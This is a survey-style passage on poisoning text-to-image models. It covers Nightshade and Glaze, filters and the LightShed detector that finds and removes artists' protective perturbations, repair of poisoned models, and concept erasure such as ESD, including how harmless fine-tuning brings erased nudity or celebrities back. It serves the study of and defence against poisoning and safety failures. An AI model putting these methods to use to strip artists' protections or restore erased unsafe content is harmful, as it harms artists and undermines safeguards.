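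## Detecting and removing poison, and whether it protects artists

A developer who trains on strangers' images can try to remove poison from the data before training or repair the model afterwards. These defences also affect artists, many of whom alter their pictures with tools such as Nightshade and Glaze to discourage unauthorised training. If a developer can find and clean those pictures, the alterations no longer protect the artists.

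### Filtering the training data

Shan and colleagues tested five defences against Nightshade, mostly with 300 poison samples per concept. Three of the defences score every image-caption pair and discard the most suspicious ones:

- A loss filter uses an unpoisoned model to calculate the training loss for each pair. Poison should have a high loss because its latent doesn't fit its caption.
- An alignment filter uses a network such as CLIP to measure how well each image fits its caption.
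- A gradient filter calculates how each pair would change the model's weights and looks for unusual changes.

The table shows how much poison each filter caught when it also discarded 10% of the clean pairs.

| Filter | Poison caught | Fall in attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 47% | under 5% |
| Alignment | 47% | under 4% |
| Gradient | under 32% | – |
| Alignment, against dirty-label poison | 89% | – |

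Removing about half the poison does little to stop Nightshade. The loss filter left 159 of the 300 poison samples, and Nightshade succeeds 70–80% of the time with 50. A filter would have to catch more than 83% of the 300 samples to leave fewer than 50. Dirty-label poison is much easier to stop, because that attack needs hundreds of samples and the alignment filter would leave only about 33 of 300.

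The alignment filter misses Nightshade because the pixel changes target Stable Diffusion's encoder and have little effect on CLIP. Shan and colleagues think this is because the two networks are trained for different tasks. The encoder must preserve fine detail for the decoder to rebuild the image, while CLIP mainly captures what the image shows.

They also report each filter's precision, the share of discarded pairs that really were poison. It was 73% for the loss filter and 63% for the alignment filter, or 91% for the alignment filter against dirty-label poison. These figures make the filters look more selective than they would be in practice, because precision depends on how common the poison is. If π is the poison's share of the data, then

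precision = (recall · π) / (recall · π + false-alarm rate · (1 − π))

where recall is the share of poison caught and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean pairs discarded. With a recall of 47% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a precision of 73% implies that about 37% of the test data was poison. In an update with 100,000 clean pairs and 300 poison samples, the same filter would discard 10,000 clean pairs to catch 141 poison samples, a precision of 1.4%.

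Whether losing those clean images matters depends on the developer. Shan and colleagues argue that unusual clean images often have a high training loss and help a model draw unusual things. A developer with billions of images might still accept losing a tenth of them, but would gain little while half the poison remained. Ding and colleagues found a worse trade-off in their own data, where an alignment cut-off that removed half the clean-label poison also removed 21% of the clean pairs.

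The fourth defence counts how often each concept appears in the captions and looks for sudden increases. Natural variation makes poison hard to detect this way. When Shan and colleagues repeatedly drew two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B, more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30%. Adding 300 poison samples to the small model's training data changed the frequency of over 91% of the poisoned concepts by less than 30%.

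A frequency check might work better on a small update to a finished model, but they didn't test this. An update of 100,000 random pairs would contain about 164 images related to an average target concept, so adding 300 poison samples would nearly triple that number. In an update of a billion pairs, the same 300 samples would be hard to notice among more than a million related images.

Recaptioning, the last defence, lowered the attack success rate by less than 6%, because the captioning model usually named the concept that people see in the picture.

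### LightShed, a detector trained on the poison

Shan and colleagues assumed that the developer has access to the method that creates the poison. But the filters they tested were general-purpose, and none was trained on examples to recognize a Nightshade perturbation (the pattern of pixel changes). They suggested that an alignment model adapted to the poison might detect it better, but left that to future work.

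Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, trained a detector on such examples. Anyone can download Nightshade and Glaze, run them on ordinary pictures and obtain as many altered ones as they need. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, describe how the detector works. It is an autoencoder that learns to suppress the subject of a picture and reconstruct only the perturbation. Given an altered picture x + δ, where δ is the perturbation, it produces an estimate δ̂. LightShed then computes the Shannon entropy of this estimate:

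H(δ̂) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Here p_k is the share of the values in δ̂ that fall into the k-th range of brightness. A completely blank map has an entropy of zero, and a map with many different values has a high one. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, LightShed treats the picture as altered and subtracts the estimate, which leaves

x_clean = x + δ − δ̂

If the estimate is accurate, the result is close to the original picture.

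LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. At that rate, a developer would usually catch all 300 poison samples in an update. A single LightShed model also recognised the perturbations of several tools, including Glaze.

The method works because the perturbations are structured. Martin and colleagues found that the changes Glaze and Nightshade make follow the content of the picture and concentrate along its dominant frequency directions, instead of spreading out like noise. Applying one tool after the other made the alteration easier to detect. This structure probably limits how well any such tool can hide its changes, since random noise would be harder to attribute to a particular tool but wouldn't move the latent of a dog image towards that of a cat.

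LightShed's main limitation is that it needs examples to learn from, so it might miss pictures altered in a different way by a new tool until somebody retrains it. Retraining takes little more than downloading the new tool and running it to produce examples. According to the LightShed project page, the researchers share their code only on request and for research, but a company could probably build its own version from the published description.

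A developer could also make detection unnecessary by using an encoder that is robust to small pixel changes, such as the one Lee and colleagues trained.

### Repairing a poisoned model

Further training on clean data removes poison from a model only slowly. Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 samples and then continued training it on random clean pairs. After 200,000 clean pairs, the attack success rate was still 84%.

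The result is less surprising when we count only the images that could correct the poisoned word. At the average frequency of the target concepts, 200,000 random pairs would contain about 330 related images, fewer than the 500 poison samples. Supplying ten times as many correct images as poison samples would take about three million random pairs. A developer who knew which word was affected would need far less data, because they could collect images of that word instead. Duan and colleagues made a repair of this kind when they weakened the poisoned association with a politician through preference training on varied joker prompts.

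Repair is even harder after implosion, when many poisoned concepts have damaged the whole model. Ding and colleagues trained a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 30,000 clean and 20,000 poisoned pairs, then trained it further on clean data. They defined accuracy as the share of pictures whose CLIP score passed their threshold.

| Additional clean pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56.6% |
| 5,000 | 66.0% |
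| 10,000 | 70.2% |
| 20,000 | 71.5% |
| 30,000 | 73.3% |
| Unpoisoned model | 90.0% |

The first 10,000 pairs recovered about 40% of the lost accuracy, while the next 20,000 added only another 10%. Ding and colleagues conclude that going back to the last healthy version of the model is probably more efficient.

That advice assumes that the developer has kept earlier versions and can tell which of them are clean. The developer has to test individual words, because a single poisoned word barely affects overall quality scores. Ten pictures per word could be enough. Suppose a clean word produces a wrong picture 8% of the time and a poisoned one 75% of the time. If the developer investigates every word with at least five failures, the test would catch about 98% of the poisoned words and flag fewer than one clean word in 1,000. This assumes that failures are independent. Some words are hard for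 any model, so comparing the results with the previous version's helps. Testing 1,000 common words would take 10,000 pictures. Rarer words would remain unchecked, although poison in some of them might also affect related words that are tested.

Returning to an earlier version of the model also means losing everything it learned from the latest update. To repeat the update safely, the developer needs a record of the data and a way to find the poison in it, or the same images will poison the model again. If the poison was already in the original training set, no unpoisoned version exists, and the developer must either repair the model or train a new one from scratch.

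Open models are also harder to correct. A company that runs its model on its own servers can quickly replace it for everyone. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but the old one remains on users' computers and in the thousands of retrained copies people have made from it.

### What Glaze and Nightshade are for

Both tools come from the same group at the University of Chicago. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* describes a discussion with artists where Ben Zhao, who co-wrote the Nightshade paper, offers his help. One of his suggestions is a tool that tracks how much of an artist's work went into a model, so that the artist could claim a share of the profits. The painter Karla Ortiz says she would love a tool that makes a model draw bananas when somebody puts her name in a prompt.

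Glaze and Nightshade protect against different uses of an artist's work. Glaze is meant to stop people from copying an artist's style by fine-tuning a model on 10 to 20 of the artist's pictures. It chooses the style of an artist whose work is in the public domain, one different enough from the artist's own to spoil the imitation but close enough to keep the changes small. It then generates a version of each picture in that style and slightly alters the original so that its features move towards those of the restyled version. A model fine-tuned on the altered pictures should imitate the wrong style, provided most or all of the fine-tuning pictures are protected.

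Nightshade targets the base model, where one artist's pictures are a tiny part of the training data. It therefore affects everyone who uses the model, including people who have never seen the artist's work. Glaze is poorly suited to poisoning a base model. When Shan and colleagues adapted its method to poison a single word, they needed 800 samples, about as many as for the dirty-label attack.

### Where the perturbations act

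Other protection tools interfere with the denoising network instead of the encoder. Their perturbations make the noise in the latent harder to predict, so they aim for

δ\* = arg max_δ 𝔼 [ ‖ε − ε_θ(z′_t, t)‖² ], where the visible size of δ is limited

and z′_t is the noisy latent of the altered picture.

Styborski and colleagues examined when and where such perturbations affect Textual Inversion, the method that learns a single new word vector. They measured the loss of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 clean and 1,000 perturbed images at 21 noise levels. The perturbations raised the loss at low and middle noise levels, up to about 600 on a scale of 1,000, but had no effect at zero or high noise levels. At high levels, the noise is easy to predict, so the program that computes the perturbation has almost no error to increase.

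The perturbation also changed which part of the picture the model associated with the new word. In one example, the photograph showed an unfamiliar object on a grassy field. The word mainly influenced the object's area after 500 training steps on clean pictures, but its influence was noisy and extended far into the surroundings after training on altered ones. The model had evidently associated the word with patterns that the perturbation added outside the object.

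Styborski and colleagues used these findings to design a training procedure that avoids most of the perturbation's influence. In tests with six kinds of perturbation, it produced images about as good as those from training on clean pictures. Compressing the pictures, a simpler and more common countermeasure, was not enough by itself.

The noise-level result may apply less to Nightshade and Glaze, because they shift an image's latent before training adds noise. If the latent of a dog picture has moved close to that of a cat picture, a noisy version of it will still resemble a noisy cat latent.

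### How well style protection holds up

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough test of protection against style copying. The researchers tested Glaze and Mist, which both target the encoder, and Anti-DreamBooth, which targets the denoising network.

For each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 once on 18 protected pictures and once on unprotected pictures, then generated images from both models for ten prompts. Five people compared each pair of images for quality and style, without knowing which model had produced which image. The result is the share of judgements that favoured the image from the model trained on protected art. A share of 50% means the protection made no difference, and a share near zero means it worked very well.

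In their own evaluation, Glaze's developers found that copying failed for 4% of unprotected pictures and succeeded for 6% of protected ones. The protected version could win a comparison only in one of those cases, so it could win at most 10% of comparisons. Hönig and colleagues measured 30% with a standard fine-tuning program and no attempt to remove the protection. Small differences in the training setup were enough to weaken Glaze considerably.

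They then processed the pictures with ordinary image tools before training. With the most effective method, the median share rose above 40% for each of the three protections. An imitator who tried four methods and chose the best image for each prompt did at least as well as one who used unprotected pictures. This comparison favours the first imitator, who gets four attempts while the second gets one, but a real imitator can also try several times.

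Glaze's developers had criticised IMPRESS, an earlier removal method, because its evaluation relied on automatic scores and because it worked poorly for contemporary artists, whose style the model didn't already know. Hönig and colleagues designed their study partly to answer these objections. They used human judges and found nearly the same result for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%).

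The evidence has some weaknesses. The judges were paid online workers, because most of the artists whom the researchers approached didn't want to take part in a study that would expose flaws in the tools. Ten artists are also too few to show which styles are easier to protect. Results varied a lot from artist to artist. Protection seemed strongest where the model copied the style badly even from unprotected pictures, but artists have no way to check whether this applies to them.

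Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which counters the specific methods in the study. *GLEAN* (2024) trained another removal tool on pictures protected with that version and reports promising results.

### Deterrence or false security

Artists have few other ways to keep their work out of training sets. They can join an opt-out list or use a file on their website to ask crawlers to stay away, but developers can ignore both, and nobody can reliably tell when they do. Copyright is of limited use against imitation because it protects particular works, not styles. Legal analysts pointed this out in 2025 when ChatGPT began producing pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, according to the University of Cambridge.

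Nightshade's creators want to give model developers a reason to respect these requests. In a statement that MediaNama (2024) quotes, they say their aim is to make training on unlicensed data more expensive, not to break models. This can work even if the poison sometimes fails, as long as a company believes that avoiding it or repairing the damage would cost more than a licence.

Shan and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. Artists don't know which websites a developer will collect images from, but poisoning needs so few samples that it can work even if most of the altered images are never used. Repairing a poisoned model is difficult, and any detector has to process millions or billions of images. Even a perfect detector would help artists if developers used it to discard the altered images, because Nightshade would then act as a machine-readable request not to train, embedded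 in the image itself.

LightShed considerably weakens this last argument because it both detects and removes the perturbation. A developer could use it to leave out protected pictures, as the artists wish, but could also use it to clean those pictures and train on them anyway. The argument about scale is also weaker than it seems. Developers already run every training image through an encoder, and many also use a captioning model, so one more network would add to the cost but probably wouldn't make training unaffordable.

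The tool also has drawbacks for artists. In the experiments, altering one picture took 94 seconds on a high-end graphics card. According to MediaNama, the changes are easier to see in art with flat colours and smooth backgrounds. The tool also has no effect on pictures that developers have already collected, as Shan confirmed to The Markup (2023).

People have nevertheless downloaded the tools in large numbers. Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in its first five days, and the LightShed project page puts the total for Glaze and Nightshade at over 8.8 million by 2025. These figures don't show how many altered pictures have reached training sets, or which words they target. If artists posted a million Nightshade pictures spread evenly over the 22,833 words in LAION-Aesthetic's captions, each word would get about 44. But artists paint some subjects much more often than others, so some words would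 get many more. "Alien" has only about 72,000 related images in that dataset. If the 2% ratio from the small model holds, 1,440 poisoned pictures could be enough to corrupt the word even in a model trained from scratch.

Artists poisoning the same word would also have to make their pictures imitate the same destination concept, as all the poison samples for a word did in the experiments. If one artist's dogs imitate cats and another's imitate bicycles, their effects partly cancel out. Shan and colleagues suggest that large rights holders could coordinate on shared terms; Disney, for example, could poison "Cinderella" and work with others on "mermaid".

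Critics worry most about what artists will do if they trust the tools. Hönig and colleagues warn that an artist who believes a picture is safe may publish work that they would otherwise keep offline. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) says that the tools give only a false sense of protection. This criticism applies more to Glaze, which promises to protect an individual's style, than to Nightshade, whose developers warned that companies would eventually find ways around it.

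The critics' other main argument is that timing favors whoever trains the model. An artist has to protect a picture before publishing it and can't change copies that others have already downloaded, while the trainer can wait for a better removal method. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) also stresses that the artist gets only one chance. A new version of the tool protects new pictures but not those already in circulation. Most artists published unprotected pictures before these tools existed, and those pictures also make copying easier.

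The argument is close to decisive for Glaze, because an imitator needs only a few pictures and can take time over each one, but it is less conclusive for Nightshade. A company training a model this year can't use a detector invented next year, so new poison could still cause damage before anyone can detect it. How long that advantage lasts depends on how quickly companies learn about new tools. Shan and colleagues told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about Nightshade before publishing it.

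Neither Nightshade's developers nor their critics document damage to a deployed model. They measured damage only in models that researchers had poisoned themselves. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that the tool has had no effect, because a company that found poison in an update could return to an earlier version without telling anyone, and outsiders would have trouble distinguishing a poisoned word from one that the model had learned badly. Nightshade could also deter developers without damaging a model, by leading them to pay for licences or leave protected pictures out of their training data, but none of these studies measured whether that has happened.

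## Removing a concept for safety, and its return

A developer can also use a small amount of training to change a finished model's weights so that it no longer draws a particular concept, such as nudity or an artist's style. This is called concept erasure, and it takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train a new model on cleaner data. But several studies have found that erased concepts can return when someone fine-tunes the model on harmless pictures of other things.

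### Training against the model's own prediction

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which removes a concept using only its name, without any images. Like guidance, ESD compares the network's noise predictions with and without a prompt. If the prompt is "Van Gogh", the difference is what the name adds to the picture at that step. ESD trains the network to shift its prediction in the opposite direction when it receives the name.

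The aim is to make an image less likely the more it looks like the concept c:

P_new(x) ∝ P\*(x) / P\*(c | x)^η

Here P\*(x) is the original model's probability of drawing image x, P\*(c | x) is the probability it implies that x shows the concept, and η sets the strength of the erasure. By Bayes' rule, P\*(c | x) is proportional to P\*(x | c) / P\*(x). Taking logarithms and then gradients turns these probabilities into quantities that the network already estimates, because its noise prediction is proportional to the gradient of the log probability. The new prediction for the concept should therefore be

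ε_target = ε\*(z_t, t) − η [ ε\*(z_t, t, c) − ε\*(z_t, t) ]

where ε\* is the original network's prediction, with c for the prompt or without any prompt.

Training uses two copies of the model and repeats four steps:

1. The copy in training partly draws a picture for "Van Gogh", which gives a noisy latent z_t.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in z_t twice, once with the name and once without.
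3. The program combines these two predictions into ε_target.
4. It adjusts the copy in training to lower the loss L = 𝔼 [ ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_target‖² ].

With η = 1, the target is twice the prediction without the name minus the prediction with it, which is the guidance formula with the two predictions swapped. Guidance then strengthens the erasure when the model generates an image. Let u be the prediction without a prompt, and d the change the name originally made to it. Guidance of strength w gave u + (1 + w)d before erasure and gives u − (1 + w)ηd afterwards, provided that u hasn't changed.

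Gandikota and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps with one latent per step, using two versions of their method. ESD-x trains only the U-Net's cross-attention layers, so it mainly affects prompts that contain the erased concept's name, and they recommend it for artists' styles. ESD-u trains the other layers, and they recommend it for nudity, which a model may draw even when the prompt doesn't mention it. When they used ESD-u to erase Van Gogh, it also removed aspects of his style from pictures in other artists' styles.

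### What erasure removes and what it damages

In a test of style removal, 13 people compared single pictures with five real works by an artist and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made each picture. Other real works by that artist scored 3.85 on average, and Stable Diffusion's imitations scored 3.21. The score was 1.12 after ESD-x and 2.00 with Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the picture away from the concept during generation without changing the weights. The study covered only five artists and art series, but the effect is large.

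Objects were harder to remove cleanly. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten ImageNet classes, one per model, with ESD-u. The table shows the share of pictures that a classifier assigned to the class in the prompt.

| Erased class | That class, before → after | The other nine, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6% → 0.4% | 75.8% → 49.4% |
| Garbage truck | 85.4% → 10.4% | 77.4% → 51.5% |
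| Parachute | 98.0% → 23.8% | 76.0% → 65.4% |
| Church | 73.8% → 54.2% | 78.7% → 71.6% |
| Average of all ten | 78.2% → 12.6% | 78.2% → 63.2% |

The model still drew recognisable churches more than half the time, sometimes with only the crosses missing. Overlap between related words doesn't fully explain the damage to the other nine classes, which include a fish and a dog. ESD-u changes layers that every prompt uses, and as *CRCE* (2025) points out, it doesn't take other concepts into account. Later benchmarks test for this damage. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that results from one, EraseBench, showed that removing a concept degrades pictures of visually or semantically related concepts.

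Stronger erasure does more damage to other concepts. For nudity, raising the erasure strength η from 1 to 10 increased the share of cases removed from 83% to 92%, but the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects rose from 7% to 34%.

Independent tests with plain prompts confirm that ESD works, but not completely. In *M-ErasureBench* (2025), the target concept appeared in 96.1% of the unedited model's pictures and 26.5% after ESD. It appeared in 18.5% after Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the closed-form edit of the cross-attention matrices, and in 15.0% after Receler, which uses adversarial training. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that churches still appeared after ESD, and that ESD was the worst of the compared methods at removing objects.

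A good score on a concept-removal test may depend on the random noise from which the image starts. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that ordinary prompts can bring back erased concepts when the starting noise is different. A developer who tests each prompt with only one noise pattern could therefore miss many failures.

Many later methods reuse ESD's loss, according to *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026). *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, which uses flow matching. That may be true of the original procedure, but *Haste Makes Waste?* cites a later method, EraseAnything, that adapts erasure to flow-matching models.

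### Return after harmless fine-tuning

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether erasure survives ordinary fine-tuning. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, then fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps on other subjects. For example, they removed 100 celebrities, then trained on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. After removing cars, ships and birds, they trained on a few pictures each of things such as trout, roses and lobsters. For four of the methods, the table gives the share of pictures in which automatic classifiers found the erased content before and after fine-tuning.

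| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Hate, violence, self-harm and harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 19% → 99% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 32% → 88% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 5% → 3% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2% → 3% | 65% → 67% |

Concept resurgence is the return of a removed concept after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning almost completely reversed ESD's removal of celebrities and objects. The effect was much weaker for the fictional character Iron Man, who appeared in 10% of pictures after ESD and fine-tuning. Results for celebrities were similar in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where fine-tuning after ESD raised the rate from 29% to 93%.

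UCE was by far the most stable method, but for unsafe content this was apparently because it had removed little that could return. The test prompts were labelled as producing an inappropriate image at least 70% of the time, and with UCE the rate was still 65% before fine-tuning.

The training pictures were "unrelated" only in that they didn't show the erased people. They were still portraits of celebrities, and some of the training and test prompts used the same wording, such as "A portrait of" followed by a name. Training on a caption also affects similar prompts, so this shared wording may have helped the model draw the erased people again.

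George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, ran a similar but more gradual test. They fine-tuned each erased model on ten other subjects in turn, using 50 generated pictures of each, and used a classifier to discard any picture that contained the erased concept. After removing golf balls, for instance, they trained on subjects ranging from golf clubs to piano keyboards. The next table, from the paper's supplement, shows how often a classifier found the erased concept before and after all ten rounds.

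| Erased concept | Unedited model | ESD | UCE | MACE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 98% | 0% → 54% | 1% → 11% | 0% → 15% | 0% → 4% |
| Dog | 100% | 18% → 100% | 0% → 5% | 28% → 49% | 0% → 22% |
| Van Gogh's style | 98% | 8% → 44% | 31% → 53% | – | 0% → 13% |
| Nudity | 95% | 24% → 73% | – | 16% → 70% | 0% → 61% |

In both studies, ESD was fragile and UCE held up much better for objects. The Van Gogh result is weaker evidence because the other subjects included Impressionism and Neo-Impressionism, and the classifier might have mistaken the fine-tuned model's pictures in those styles for his. The supplement also describes the order of the ten subjects in two contradictory ways, so it is impossible to tell from the intermediate results whether closely related or unrelated pictures caused most of the return.

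The last row matters most for safety. Receler was the most stable method for golf balls and Van Gogh's style, but the classifier found nudity in 61% of Receler's pictures after fine-tuning. George and colleagues still list Receler and MACE as resistant for nudity, apparently because they count nudity as having returned only if the pictures also match the prompts nearly as well as the original model's did.

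Fine-tuning can also bring back an erased object when the prompt names something else. In one of Suriyakumar and colleagues' examples, a prompt for an airplane produced a car. This happened with less than 1% of 2,000 prompts for every method.

Image classifiers show the same fragility. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made classifiers forget particular training examples. Further training on only the other examples raised accuracy on the forgotten ones from about 50% to nearly 100%.

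### Why later training can reverse it

ESD's loss applies only during erasure. Later fine-tuning uses the ordinary loss, which trains the model to draw accurately whatever the new captions describe and does not keep the old concept suppressed. If both kinds of training change the same weights, fine-tuning may undo the erasure by accident.

Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse this in a much simpler model, a linear one. They compare the directions E that the erased concept occupied with the directions F along which fine-tuning pushes the weights. The part of the fine-tuning gradient that falls in E has a size of at least

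2 √(1 − α_t) · √γ

where 1 − α_t is the proportion of noise in the training example and γ measures the overlap between E and F. They conclude that any overlap makes some return inevitable. However, γ is the smallest overlap for any direction in F. If even one fine-tuning direction has nothing to do with the erased concept, γ is zero and the formula guarantees nothing. The analysis explains how a concept could return, but it doesn't prove that this must happen, even in the linear model.

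### Removed, or only out of reach

There are two ways to interpret a model that stops drawing churches when the prompt asks for one. It may have lost the ability to draw them, or the word may no longer lead to an ability that remains. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call these destruction-based removal and guidance-based avoidance. (Two members of the team, Gandikota and Bau, had helped to develop ESD.)

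Prompting for a church after it has been erased can't show whether the model has lost the concept or merely avoids it, since either way the picture has no church. Lu and colleagues therefore used several other tests on ten objects and three art styles. One searches for any input that still produces the concept, another supplies related visual context, and a third adds randomness during drawing. They also recorded what the model drew instead as the erasure grew stronger. A model that has lost the concept should settle on a consistent substitute, while one that merely avoids it should draw varied pictures, much as it would without a prompt.

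The table shows the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised unrelated concepts that the model should still draw. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the erased concept less likely, and STEREO trains against inputs that might bring the concept back.

| Method | Plain prompt | Input search | Visual context | Unrelated concepts |
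|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4% | 71% | 62% | 75% |
| ESD-x | 4% | 66% | 55% | 71% |
| ESD-u | 1% | 32% | 37% | 70% |
| STEREO | 0% | 6% | 21% | 53% |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 1% | 3% | 52% |

All five methods appear to remove the concept almost perfectly when tested with plain prompts. The other tests suggest that UCE and ESD-x mostly block the link between the word and the concept, and that gradient ascent comes closest to removing the concept itself. But gradient ascent also damages unrelated concepts the most. Some of what the tests recover may come from the tests themselves, because an optimised input or a visual hint contains information about the concept. Running the same tests on a model that had never seen the concept would show how much.

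*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) also concludes that ESD and UCE leave much of the model's ability to generate the erased concept in place. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* found similarly that unlearning methods in other networks often appear to work because the final layer no longer matches the internal features, which still contain the information.

UCE best resisted accidental reversal by harmless fine-tuning, even though it leaves most of the ability intact and did worst in the search for inputs. This is possibly because UCE redirects a celebrity's name to a general idea such as "a person", and pictures of other celebrities contain nothing that would link the name to the right face again. ESD instead trains the network to steer away from the face when it receives the name. Fine-tuning on other portraits may weaken that general avoidance and expose a link between name and face that was still there.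 Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

*Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026) ranks the methods differently again. It examined 31 erased models and estimated how thoroughly each method had removed the concept from the network's noise predictions. Fine-tuning methods such as ESD removed more than closed-form edits such as UCE, and steering at drawing time removed nothing. Yet in Suriyakumar and colleagues' tests with celebrities, harmless fine-tuning reversed ESD's erasures most completely, so a developer who needs erasure to survive later training has to test for that separately.

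### Filtering the data before training

A developer can also leave unwanted images out of the training data, as Stability AI did with explicit images for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Gandikota and colleagues compared this filtering with erasure on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector flagged 796 pictures from version 1.4, 417 from the filtered version 2.0 and 134 from version 1.4 after erasure with ESD.

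The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because version 2.0 also has a different text encoder. Fixing a gap in the filter after training is also expensive, because the developer has to train the model again. Some users complained that removing explicit images and other subjects had made the pictures worse.

Filtering likely has an advantage over erasure, because fine-tuning on unrelated pictures can't bring back a concept the model never learned. But the 417 flagged pictures show that version 2.0 had learned some of what the filter was meant to exclude. Filtering also doesn't stop a user from teaching the model something new, though the DreamBooth results suggest that unfamiliar subjects take more pictures to learn. None of these studies compared a filtered model with an erased one after the same harmless fine-tuning.

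### Erasure built to survive fine-tuning

Several groups have tried to make erasure last. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) reports tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL. After fine-tuning on harmless pictures, models with ordinary erasure still sometimes produced harmful images, while those with the paper's new method consistently did not. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also reports that leading methods largely failed after fine-tuning on entirely harmless datasets. It proposes a more resilient method called ResAlign. The evidence for each new method comes from the group that designed it.

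*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) aims to make a model slower to relearn what it has forgotten. Its best variant for nudity cut ESD's nudity score from 0.413 to 0.224, but it did not make relearning slower, as the measure of relearning delay fell from 538 to 524.

The independent evidence is mixed. George and colleagues' tests of Receler were encouraging for objects but discouraging for nudity. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tested the harder case, in which someone deliberately tries to restore a concept, here Van Gogh's style. AdvUnlearn still suppressed the style in 72.5% of pictures, down from 92% before the attempt. ESD, UCE and two other methods suppressed it in only 1.5% to 18.5%. UCE's stability under harmless fine-tuning therefore gives little protection against deliberate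 restoration.

### Open weights and hosted services

The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blocked unsafe pictures after the model had drawn them, but users can run the model without it because the code and weights are public. Gandikota and colleagues developed ESD partly to solve this problem, and argued that removing a concept from the weights makes them safe to distribute. The later results contradict that claim. An erased model may be safer when released, but the developer cannot control how others train it afterwards.

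A company that hosts a model can check prompts before the model draws and pictures before users see them, so a concept that returns in the weights doesn't necessarily reach the user. It can also repeat the erasure and its tests after every update, or withdraw the model. These checks can fail, but the company can fix them for everyone at once, which the developer of an open model can't do.

Harmless fine-tuning is a particular problem for open models because the person doing it may not know that it has brought back a removed concept. Someone who trains a model on portraits of friends has no reason to test whether it now draws violence or an erased celebrity. If the training produced a LoRA, a user who notices the problem can remove it.

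Suriyakumar and colleagues ask who is responsible when this happens, the developer who released a model whose safeguard didn't last or the user who removed the safeguard without meaning to. They leave the question open. A developer can at least fine-tune a copy of the model on harmless pictures before release, measure which removed concepts return and publish the results, so that users know which concepts to test for after their own training.
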